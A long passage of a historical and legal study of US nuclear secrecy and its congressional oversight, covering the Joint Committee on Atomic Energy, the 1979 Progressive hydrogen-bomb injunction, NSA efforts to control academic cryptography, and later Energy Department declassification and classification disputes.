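In its report on the bill, the Joint Committee defended its record by citing eight publications as examples of the information it already published. Six were about civilian energy, research or trade, one was about reactors for warships, and one was about telling earthquakes from underground explosions. None was about the weapons themselves, about which Symington had been unable to get answers. Because the new law favoured unclassified reports, members would mostly get a better summary of what they could already read, and the Joint Committee would decide how much more to tell them.

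### Captured, or merely close

In 1976 Common Cause charged that the Joint Committee promoted nuclear power for the industry. This was an accusation of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Warner also noticed how protective the committee had become, but he counted this as an attraction when weighing whether a similar committee would suit the CIA. He described a representative who had first wanted a joint committee on intelligence because of the CIA's failures but, after learning more about the agency, simply thought a committee could help it with Congress and the public. Warner added that the same thing had happened with atomic energy.

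The Joint Committee's defenders could answer that nobody can oversee reactor physics or bomb design without close involvement. A more hostile committee might have learned less, because officials tend to tell critics only what they must. The fallout hearings support this view, since legislators new to the field would have struggled to plan two weeks of testimony on radiation biology, let alone notice a weak answer.

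But the miners' case is hard to explain as a necessary consequence of relying on experts. Nobody needed secret knowledge to understand that men were breathing too much radon and that fans would help. Eisenbud had proposed a remedy as early as 1948, and in 1956 he told the Commission's medical advisers that the Commission should pay more for ore if needed to cover the cost of ventilation.

The committee often pushed the Commission to do more, so "capture" is not quite the right word. But an overseer that shares its agency's aims has little reason to look for harm that might slow the programme down.

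### The CIA without a joint committee

The CIA, by comparison, worked mainly under executive secrecy in the same years, and four subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw it. In 1961 a member of the House Rules Committee was surprised to learn that there were so many. Members of Congress repeatedly proposed a joint committee like the one for atomic energy, introducing an average of more than 20 resolutions in each of the five Congresses before 1965. The most serious attempt came in 1956, when Senator Mike Mansfield and 35 co-sponsors proposed forming one from members of the existing subcommittees.

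Supporters of a joint committee wanted closer supervision of the CIA and thought a respected committee would calm suspicion of the agency. The existing overseers replied that they already supervised it well. One of them, Representative Paul Kilday, pointed out that the CIA had appeared before committees 46 times in 1959 and 1960. Some other opponents objected that joint committees weakened the separation of the two houses, and others feared leaks. Warner thought the fear of leaks was exaggerated, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had an excellent record, but he worried that a full-time staff member might one day publish a book.

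Warner thought the structure of intelligence work posed a greater difficulty. The atomic committee dealt mainly with one agency, whereas an intelligence committee would deal with five or six, each of which already answered to other committees. He also thought an active committee would intrude on the president's control of foreign policy. Members who learned in advance of an operation like the Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, might object to the State Department and the White House, lose the argument, and then go public. Warner considered this a danger, but for anyone worried about executive capture, it is close to the purpose of oversight.

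Congress did not create the joint committee. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, the opening of Americans' mail, and drug tests on people who had not consented. It also described the agency's surveillance of Vietnam War opponents, which Presidents Johnson and Nixon had encouraged.

The Commission had a stronger overseer than the CIA and better rules on experiments, but it did not reliably follow them. The Advisory Committee found that the CIA did not formally require consent until an executive order made it do so in 1976, while the Commission had written its first requirements in 1947. The Commission also required hospitals and laboratories that used its isotopes to set up committees to review the risks, and they widely complied. Congressional scrutiny may partly explain this system, but unlike the CIA, the Commission also dealt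 with the public, openly supplying isotopes to doctors across the country who would have noticed a careless supplier.

It is hard to credit the Joint Committee with whatever the Commission did better than the CIA, because the two agencies had different work, staff and reasons to hide things, and the CIA was also subject to some congressional oversight. The Joint Committee was powerful and had a legal right to information, yet the Commission still kept secrets for years to protect itself. The comparison is much less informative about executive capture. The Commission's officials hid the injections to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, not to help a president gain power, whereas the CIA's surveillance of war opponents served presidents directly. The Joint Committee never faced a similar case in the atomic programme, so its record cannot settle whether it would have stopped a president from using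 a secret programme against domestic opponents.

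## The Progressive case and the attempt to extend the model to cryptography, 1975 to 1981

The Commission and the Joint Committee, both of which Congress had abolished by 1979, dealt almost entirely with secrets that the government already held. The born secret doctrine also makes a nuclear idea secret when a private citizen thinks of it. No court considered this claim to private ideas until 1979, when the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb. In the same years, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sought similar control over private research on codes.

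### Private nuclear ideas before 1979

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the "born classified" doctrine in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations appended to its 1980 report on private ideas. He found that the Commission had relied on the doctrine throughout its existence but had almost never used the term.

The question of whether Restricted Data covered private work arose as early as 1947. Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission he saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the Act to private activities was difficult, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee, but no amendment followed.

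For the next decade the Commission avoided the problem by giving companies access to Restricted Data only under contracts or permits that bound them to its security rules. This let it control what they discovered without relying on the doctrine. Critics still wanted the law changed. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, told the Joint Committee that atomic data should be "born free" unless Congress or the Commission had a specific reason to restrict them. In 1956 an advisory panel recommended confining born secrecy to weapons. The Commission replied that this would let the military decide whether to classify the reactor technology it developed, a decision that then belonged to a civilian agency. Congress did not change the definition.

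In 1960 several companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might make bomb material in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission's staff noticed that companies that wanted no government data would need no permit, so the Commission extended its centrifuge rules to them in 1961. Its staff then spent five years drafting a broader regulation for what they called "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act covered such data, because he would have expected Congress to say so if it had intended so drastic a step. The New York City Bar Association found only "fragile support" for the regulation in the statute and thought it would violate the First Amendment. In January 1969 the commissioners were still unconvinced that they had the authority, and never issued the regulation. The Commission returned to its 1950s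 practice of controlling such data through contracts that involved no money.

The Commission's lawyers and the Justice Department had argued for years about a reading of the Act that government lawyers presented in 1979 as Congress's plain intention.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that plutonium needed better protection. He reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, but they cite no official decision. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, did not mention Phillips in 1980 when he counted nine people whose nuclear writings the government had recently classified. Zhang and Henderson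 may mean only that an accurate design would have been born secret, even without an official decision.

### Howard Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with little scientific training. The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, assigned him an article on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. He read what government scientists had published and interviewed scientists and officials. By the end of February 1979 he had about 18 manuscript pages and seven hand-drawn sketches of how the weapon works. The government never alleged that he had stolen classified papers or had access to them.

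Judge Robert Warren recounted the dispute in his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On 27 February the Energy Department received a copy of the article, with a letter from the managing editor asking it to check the technical details. Officials told the editors that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish the article in full unless a court intervened. The government sued on 8 March under the Act's injunction clause, and Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

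The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were already public. But it argued that he had combined concepts that nobody had published together, and that public facts could become secret once a writer had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore that the design ideas in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature. An affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* identified one passage as a very general account of the Teller-Ulam idea, which had led to the first successful American hydrogen bomb tests.

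This argument has some merit, because a skilled reader can learn more from published facts than their publishers intended. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. But the example also helps the defence, because if one able person can work out a secret from public material, a foreign government that employs many such people can too.

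The magazine's lawyers argued that Morland had used only information that any diligent reader could find. They cited Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on American aircraft production from magazines, catalogues and conversations and sent them to Germany before the United States entered the Second World War. A federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because the sources were open to anyone. The lawyers also argued that the Act was too vague, since an ordinary citizen has no way to know which nuclear facts the government has declassified.

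### Warren's ruling

On 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction barring the magazine from publishing the disputed passages until a full trial. He acknowledged that courts presume prior restraints to be unconstitutional and that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The main obstacle was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government had no suitable statute to rely on in that case. Justice Byron White, who voted for the newspapers, said the government had failed to justify an injunction "at least in the absence of" clear and limited authority from Congress. Warren thought the Atomic Energy Act supplied that authority, and called it the "most vital difference" between the two cases. He also thought the Vietnam history, which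 covered events at least three years old, was more likely to cause embarrassment than to harm security.

A law that Congress had written partly to limit officials thus gave them a stronger case against the press than a president's classification order had. The statute may not have decided the outcome, because Warren also concluded that the danger was great enough to justify an injunction without any statute.

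The government relied on section 224(b) of the Act, which forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that the disclosure will do harm. The section covers anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" the data but does not mention publishing. Warren held, with little discussion, that those words included printing in a magazine. Two law professors who had studied the Act's legislative history, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, had found nothing in it to settle the point.

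On intent, the editors said they believed publication would benefit the country by showing that secrecy gave it no real security, but Warren found that they had reason to believe it would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson object that he seemed to take the editors' state of mind for granted once he had decided that the information was dangerous. His findings suggest another basis, because officials had telephoned and met the editors to warn them of the danger. But if an official warning is enough to give a writer "reason to believe", the government can satisfy the test in almost any case by issuing one.

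Warren mainly considered the harm that publication might cause. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, so delay was evidently possible. He compared the article to wartime reports of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government might suppress.

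Judge Warren's deciding consideration was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, but wrongly allowing publication might result in a nuclear war.

Warren's reasoning addresses the size of the danger better than its immediacy. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan had required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster. Warren wrote only that the article "could possibly" help a foreign government, and the harm he described would occur only if that government learned from the article, built the necessary industry and later used or threatened to use the weapon. His defenders can reply that a test of immediacy makes little sense for weapon designs, because a published design cannot be recalled, even if the bomb is years away. This is a serious objection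 to Brennan's test, but the same argument would also justify suppressing a good deal of ordinary physics.

The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, urged both sides to settle. It warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might raise the same conflict. Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the press, who would try to agree on specific cuts within ten days. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued the injunction.

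### How the case ended

The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, and he held a closed hearing on 12 June, according to his *Memorandum and Order*. The injunction stayed in force. In July the Supreme Court refused to order a faster appeal, partly because it blamed the magazine for delays in filing. The federal appeals court in Chicago heard the case in September.

Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who was interested in nuclear weapons, had concluded that the Energy Department was applying a stricter standard to Morland than to its own scientists. On 27 August he sent an 18-page letter describing much the same design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The department told recipients that the letter was classified. On 15 September the government obtained a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The next day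 the Madison Press Connection, a small Wisconsin paper, published the whole letter. The government had not known that the paper had a copy. It abandoned both cases on 17 September, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

The appeals court therefore never ruled. Warren's decision was a preliminary order by a single trial judge, so no other court has to follow it, and he did not directly address the born secret doctrine. It remains unsettled whether Congress meant Restricted Data to include a private person's work, whether the First Amendment allows that, and when scattered facts count as public. In practice, the case showed that the government could use a statute and sworn statements from senior officials to keep a magazine from publishing an article for six months, but could not stop someone else from reaching the same answer.

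A settlement in September 1980 opened about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants paid their own legal costs of about $250,000.

The lawsuit had also confirmed the secret it was meant to protect. Despite the rule against commenting on published designs, Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, swore in a public affidavit that Morland's article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of a hydrogen bomb. Without that statement, a foreign scientist reading the article would not have known whether Morland had guessed right.

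### The House inquiry of 1980

A House subcommittee chaired by Richardson Preyer, a North Carolina Democrat, held hearings on the case in 1980. The Energy Department told the subcommittee that the Act had been an "effective legal mechanism". When members asked for details, officials often refused because the Justice Department was still considering prosecutions. McCloskey suggested that the Energy Department's real weapon was the threat of the law, since no jury would convict. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, replied, "That may very well be true", but denied that this was a deliberate policy. Department witnesses also acknowledged that the Act does not forbid private people to possess Restricted Data. The committee concluded that the government could not make private people submit their work for clearance.

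In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, asking him to investigate whether the government had released nuclear secrets in its own court papers. They warned that officials who could classify selectively could influence public debate. The Energy Department classified their letter. It lifted the classification on 19 March 1980, the day before a hearing on the Progressive case. By then, a publication with a national readership had printed the letter in full.

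The department may have had a technical reason, because a letter explaining which statement reveals a secret can itself reveal it, but the timing suggests that politics played a part. The statute offered the scientists little help, since the definition of Restricted Data has no exception for complaints to legislators. Three years earlier they could have written to the Joint Committee, whose staff handled such secrets.

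The committee's report of December 1980 made no findings or recommendations on Restricted Data. Its members had not yet received the newly opened court papers, so they published a factual account and promised to judge the case and the Act later. McCloskey did not want to wait, and proposed a bill to exclude lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The bill would also have required proof that a private citizen specifically intended to injure the United States or help another country. Either change would have badly weakened the case against Morland. Congress adopted neither, and both the definition and the "reason to believe" test remain in the law.

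### The NSA and academic cryptography

The committee did reach conclusions about cryptography, the science of codes. Until the 1970s, almost everyone doing advanced work on codes worked for a government. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Banks and computer companies had begun to need strong codes for electronic payments and messages, and academic research grew quickly.

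The NSA feared that foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and replace them, so that the United States would lose valuable intelligence. The agency also feared that academics might independently publish methods that the American government used, which would help foreign codebreakers.

NSA staff and associates at first claimed powers the agency did not have. In June 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, that by law only the NSA could fund cryptography. Neither the foundation's lawyers nor the NSA's found such a law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten, the programme director they met, replied that no such directive applied to research. He recorded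 their later remark that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of research proposals but refused to accept secret objections to them.

Later that year Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, giving only his home address. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), he warned that papers at a coming symposium might expose their authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The institute held the symposium anyway. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls that Stanford's lawyer advised him to present his students' papers himself, so he spoke while the students stood silently beside him. The government took no action.

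The NSA had one tool that clearly applied to private citizens, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency considers that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. About 3,500 such orders were in force in 1980. In April 1978 the NSA obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, for a cryptographic device developed with National Science Foundation money. It withdrew the order after a public outcry.

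The invention law is narrower than the born secret doctrine. Secrecy begins only when an official issues an order, and the order applies only to people who seek a patent, so a researcher who publishes an idea without seeking one is not covered. Inventors can also claim compensation, though the committee found this right "more illusory than real". It counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, compared with more than 41,000 secrecy requests by the military's patent board. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified. The NSA had only seven orders in force by 1980, and six of them covered inventions from the 1930s.

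### Inman's case for a law

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, changed its approach. He met Hellman in 1978 and began speaking publicly about the agency, which its directors had rarely done. In October 1978 he told the journal Science that he wanted the NSA to have authority over cryptology like the Energy Department's authority over atomic research. In a speech in January 1979 he said that while others worried that the government had too much power over private cryptology, he worried that it had too little. He warned that unrestrained public discussion could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its secrets.

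The comparison with atomic energy was reasonable in one respect. In both fields, a private discovery could affect national security before any official had seen it, so ordinary classification would come too late. The presidential order of the time, like today's, generally did not cover privately funded research, so only a statute could extend secrecy to it.

Researchers replied that the gap was not worth closing. Hellman argued that most countries with important secrets already had good codes and that the rest were improving theirs. He cited an estimate by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, that the NSA could read only four per cent of the messages it intercepted. He also argued that the United States, as the most computerised country, had the most to lose from weak codes in its banks and telephone networks, and concluded that strong public cryptography would itself improve national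 security. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right about the intelligence losses, because Inman could see secret evidence that Hellman could not. Hellman's point about the vulnerability of civilian networks required no secret evidence and has held up well.

Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal Cryptologia, wrote that governments used so many different systems that officials could declare "almost any selected concept" to be critical knowledge. He added that the NSA had classified a paper by William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his time, after it had circulated freely around the world for 30 years. Nuclear secrets are also hard to define, as McMahon's committee found in 1946, but Congress could at least tie the definition to bombs, a few materials and the energy they produce. Cryptography is largely mathematics, much of which has other uses.

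Lawyers in the executive branch also disagreed with Inman. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The office thought prepublication review might be lawful with precise rules and proper safeguards. Inman told Congress that he thought the opinion was wrong and that it did not bind the NSA.

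The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, and no law or policy that gave the NSA authority over such research. It advised the National Science Foundation to reject the NSA's attempts to involve itself in grants on security grounds, and told the State Department to rewrite its export rules. It warned that if Congress did nothing, cryptography might acquire the status of Restricted Data through a regulation or a private agreement.

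### Voluntary review and its fate

By then Inman was pursuing an agreement. He told the subcommittee in March 1980 that he wanted to find out "what kind of regulation, not necessarily what kind of legislation" would satisfy both sides, and favoured a board of experts drawn from each. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to negotiate with the agency. The committee found that the group's public members had accepted "on faith" that open research posed threats the NSA could not describe, and that by mid-September 1980 nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion.

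In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors would be free to refuse and publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research.

Congress never created a second born secret category, and no recorded vote explains why. The agreement removed much of the pressure for one, since the agency that wanted a law had accepted something less. Any bill would also have had to overcome the Justice Department's constitutional doubts, soon after the government had abandoned its only court test of the atomic version. The politics had also changed since 1946. Few private businesses were there to object when Congress put atomic energy under a government monopoly, but by 1980 companies and universities were already developing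 and selling codes.

The atomic model also fit cryptography poorly because using a code required no restricted materials. When Hansen's letter appeared, the government still controlled plutonium and enriched uranium, and nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the letter alone. Anyone with a computer could use a published code, so the government would have had to rely entirely on secrecy. The Progressive case had just shown how easily secrecy could fail once private people could work out the answer.

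The voluntary system had little visible effect at first. By January 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 25 papers and found problems with none, according to Daniel Schwartz, its recently departed chief lawyer. Supporters could take this as proof that review did no harm, but it also suggests that academics either were not publishing the dangerous material Inman had feared or were not submitting it to the NSA.

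Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, wanted to apply the idea more widely. In a speech that month he named computer hardware and software, lasers, crop forecasts and manufacturing methods as fields where publication could harm national security. He predicted a "tidal wave" of public outrage over leaks of technology, according to a Washington Post story that Gilmore (1994) reproduced in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman*. John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned against controls on cryptography, observed 12 years later that the outrage had never come. Instead, about half of the technical societies had changed their rules to forbid closed or censored meetings. Academic cryptography became a large open field, and in the 1990s the government relied mainly on export controls to limit the spread of strong codes.

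## The statute after its overseer was abolished, 1977 to 2024

By 1977, both the Commission that applied the statutory definition of Restricted Data and the Joint Committee that oversaw the Commission had been abolished. The definition remained in force, while academic cryptography stayed largely open.

### One secretary and many committees

The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the Commission's weapons work in 1975, and in 1977 Congress merged it into a new Department of Energy under a single secretary. A new president could choose the secretary at once, instead of inheriting most of the five commissioners as earlier presidents had. A secretary also has no colleagues of equal rank who might object in public.

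In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration to run the weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy*. President Clinton signed the law on 5 October but objected to parts of it. Congress put the agency inside the Department of Energy, so the secretary remained in overall charge.

On paper, Congress gave its ordinary committees a broader right to information than the Joint Committee had held. The State Department had only had to answer the Joint Committee's requests, but the US Code now requires it to keep committees informed about the national security side of nuclear technology without being asked. Each committee is entitled only to information within its own subject, however, so officials can comply without giving any one committee all the information. It also became harder for committees to borrow agency staff, because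 they must pay for the staff's time and first get written consent from another committee of their own chamber.

### The end of the legislative veto

Six years later Congress lost its strongest formal power over nuclear decisions. Since 1958 it had been able to use a concurrent resolution to block certain agreements to share military nuclear information. In 1978 it gave itself similar vetoes over exports of nuclear facilities, materials and technology, and over some agreements on spent fuel and reactor development.

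The Supreme Court ended this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had overstayed a student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge found that deporting him would cause extreme hardship and suspended the deportation. The law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House did so for Chadha and five other people. Members passed the resolution without a printed copy, debate or a recorded vote.

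The Court reasoned that the House's action was legislative in purpose and effect because it overruled the attorney general and required a man's deportation. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both houses and then go to the president to sign or veto. The House resolution met neither requirement. The nuclear vetoes used concurrent resolutions, which pass both houses but do not go to the president, so they were also invalid under the Court's reasoning. Justice Byron White listed the 1978 nuclear law in an appendix to his dissent and estimated that the decision would end nearly 200 provisions. He thought Congress needed the veto to check agencies to which it had given broad powers.

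The Court also held that the rest of the immigration provision could stand without the veto. The attorney general therefore kept the power to suspend deportations, but Congress lost its check on it. The executive gained in the same way wherever a nuclear provision survived without its legislative veto. Before 1983 a simple majority in each house could stop a nuclear agreement. Afterwards, if the president vetoed Congress's disapproval, Congress needed two-thirds of each house to override him. The waiting periods that made up most of the Joint Committee's old powers were less affected, because they only delayed a decision.

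### Hazel O'Leary's openness programme

Secrecy under the Act changed little until the Cold War ended. In 1992 the Energy Department's classification office completed a review of nuclear weapons classification policy, which the department's *Classification Policy Study* (1993) called the first fundamental one since the original Act. If so, the Joint Committee had not brought about such a review in its 30 years.

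Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's first energy secretary, began acting on the study's conclusions at a press conference on 7 December 1993. She revealed that the United States had carried out 204 unannounced nuclear tests, about a fifth of its total. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) dates them between 1963 and 1990 and reports that 36 accidentally released radioactive particles into the air, apparently without lasting damage. In *Openness*, O'Leary (1993) explained that officials had wanted to stop the Soviet Union from monitoring the tests. People who followed the subject had guessed that there were about half as many secret tests. These tests began when the Joint Committee was near the height of its power and continued for 13 years after its abolition, so the government withheld them from the public both with an overseer and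 without one.

O'Leary also disclosed that the country had used about 89 tonnes of plutonium in weapons production, and how much mercury the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had used, which doctors treating the plant's workers needed to know. Some of the pressure for release came from weapons scientists. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, had written to the department four times asking it to declassify research on fusion energy. She released about 80 per cent of that research and held back the rest because it might help a country trying to build a bomb.

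According to Brookings' *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data*, later releases included the size of the American arsenal each year from 1949 to 1961 and the number of weapons retired each year until 1989. The Defense Department approved these releases, as the Act requires for data on military use. In 1996 Russia published a list of all 715 Soviet tests in nearly the same format as the American list.

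Document review moved more slowly. In 1993, O'Leary said that 32 million pages were awaiting review and that a freedom of information request took 18 months on average. The Department of Energy (1997) reported that in the 1996 fiscal year it had reviewed about 6.2 million pages and found that 3.5 million of them could be declassified or were already unclassified. At that rate, the 1993 backlog would have taken about five years to review.

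O'Leary did all this without a new law. Section 142 had always required the head of the agency to declassify whatever was safe to release, and her predecessors had the same power but used it far less. Openness therefore depended on who was secretary. In February 1996 O'Leary requested a public history of the country's highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. Her department finished it in 1997, after she had left, and formally declassified it in early 2001. That June, Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) noted that the department had still not released it and would not explain why. O'Leary had also renamed the Office of Classification the Office of Declassification, but the old name had been restored by 2010.

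### A proposal to end born secrecy

O'Leary's department also asked whether the Act itself was at fault. A group under Albert Narath, an executive at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, spent nearly two years reviewing the more than 50 classification guides used at headquarters. The group recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. It argued in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) that making information secret without any official's decision encouraged overclassification.

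They proposed adding a few words to the definition of Restricted Data so that it would cover "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy" on the three nuclear subjects. Nothing would then be secret until the secretary designated it. They also wanted the secretary to be able to reclassify information after releasing it, which they thought would make officials less timid because a mistake would no longer be permanent. The Formerly Restricted Data category would disappear, and its contents would either return to Restricted Data or become ordinary national security information.

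Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), a panel advising the secretary, agreed that classification should require a deliberate act by the government. But they gave a good reason to be careful about what to release. In June 1991 international inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying 60-ton magnets away from a military site. Iraq was enriching uranium with a machine based on a 1940s American design that the nuclear powers had long considered obsolete.

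The proposed wording would probably have reduced secrecy, but it would also have given a presidential appointee more discretion. McMahon's committee had made the definition cover the whole field in 1946 so that officials could only remove information from it. Under the reviewers' plan, a secretary could have added and removed secrets within the three subjects at will, much as officials do under the presidential order. Congress did not change the words "all data". In the programme's fifth year, Weeks judged in *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?* that its reforms "only scratch the surface".

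### How Congress slowed declassification

Congress tightened the law in the late 1990s. Clinton's 1995 order on classification exempted Restricted Data from its automatic release of old records, but the files of any agency that had dealt with weapons could contain nuclear secrets, and agencies were releasing such files in bulk.

In 1998 the Senate proposed that every federal agency inspect all its records more than 25 years old for nuclear information. The House had no such provision, and the two compromised in Congress' *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998). Agencies had to check page by page any records that were not "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. Bulk declassification stopped until 60 days after the energy secretary and the national archivist sent Congress a plan. The House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend to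 slow "much needed efforts" to reduce the amount of classified material.

The next year, while Congress was investigating claims that China had stolen American warhead designs, Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott secured an extension of the rule to records that officials had already cleared for release. Lott's office presented the measure as a way to find out how much nuclear weapons information had escaped, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

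By 2006 the department's reviewers had examined 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million. They found 2,766 documents containing classified nuclear information, at about $3,300 per page withdrawn, according to figures that the historian William Burr obtained and Aftergood (2006) reported in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*. That works out to roughly one page withdrawn for every 30,000 examined. The secrets were unevenly spread, with a single recent batch of about 465,000 pages yielding 736 of them. Burr thought it understandable to retrieve weapon designs, but argued that better guidelines would have kept reviewers from withdrawing documents of little or no sensitivity.

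The delay lasted much longer than the search. The Federation of American Scientists later named the Kyl-Lott amendment as the main reason the National Declassification Center would miss a target the president had set.

In these years, the executive branch was more open about nuclear history than Congress was. Some legislators wanted more openness. Representative John Spratt had proposed amending the Act shortly before O'Leary took office, and a House subcommittee had published its findings on the radiation experiments in 1986. But the reports that Congress required suggest that most members worried more about leaks, for which they could easily be blamed, than about needless secrecy, which few voters notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, the energy secretary had to tell the armed services committees every quarter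 about secrets that had been released by accident. The provision required no equivalent report on records that officials had withheld without good reason.

### Laser enrichment and private research

In June 2001 the energy secretary used the Act to classify work the government had not produced. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers, called SILEX, since 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC had bought the rights to develop it further. The process was reputed to be cheaper than existing methods, and a cheaper method would help weapons makers as well as power companies.

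The Federal Register (2001) carried a short notice that the secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice did not describe those elements, and it was the first under the department's rule on classifying private information.

Secrecy News later described the case as unique, then corrected itself. The head of the classification office knew of at least one other, also involving laser enrichment, and a former head recalled a third from the early 1970s, when the government treated some of a private company's fusion technology as secret. In 1969 the commissioners had doubted that they had authority over private data, but in 1972 the Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium, to report once a method worked.

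SILEX shows that officials will use the Act on private research, but it leaves the legal questions from the Progressive case unanswered because the owners did not contest the decision. An official called the process "non-adversarial". A company like theirs needs government licences and may not mind rules that also keep its methods from competitors. A researcher who wanted to publish, as Morland did, would have had more reason to contest the decision. Secrecy also did not prevent commercial use. FAS reported that regulators licensed General Electric-Hitachi in 2012 to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, despite objections that the technology could help weapons spread.

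### Secretary Chu's request

Ten years later the Act's text constrained the department itself. Officials had moved some weapon design information into Formerly Restricted Data so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use it more easily. This information included details of how weapons are armed, fuzed and protected against unauthorised use. In August 2011 Steven Chu, President Obama's energy secretary, told Congress that some of it needed the stricter protection of Restricted Data.

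Neither Chu nor Obama could order the change, because the Act let data leave the Restricted Data category but not return to it. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reported the following January that Congress had not acted. It added that the power to take back a few design secrets might make the department less reluctant to see the Formerly Restricted Data category abolished. Congress granted that power in 2013 but did not abolish Formerly Restricted Data.

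Chu's letter, Clinton's exemption for Restricted Data, and O'Leary's care to get the Defense Department's agreement are good evidence that officials treated the statute as binding even without a joint committee to enforce it. But in each case the statute governed how officials could release or handle nuclear information. It did not make any president reveal the secret tests, and it did not stop O'Leary's successors from leaving a declassified history unpublished for years. No president of this period is known to have used nuclear secrecy against domestic opponents, so the Act's power to prevent that remained untested.

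### "Fully and currently informed" after the Joint Committee

Before Congress abolished the Joint Committee, it copied the committee's best-known right, to be kept "fully and currently informed", into intelligence oversight. After the Church inquiry, the Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. The Congressional Research Service notes that the language creating both committees repeats the phrase exactly, and asks whether the words had lost their earlier force.

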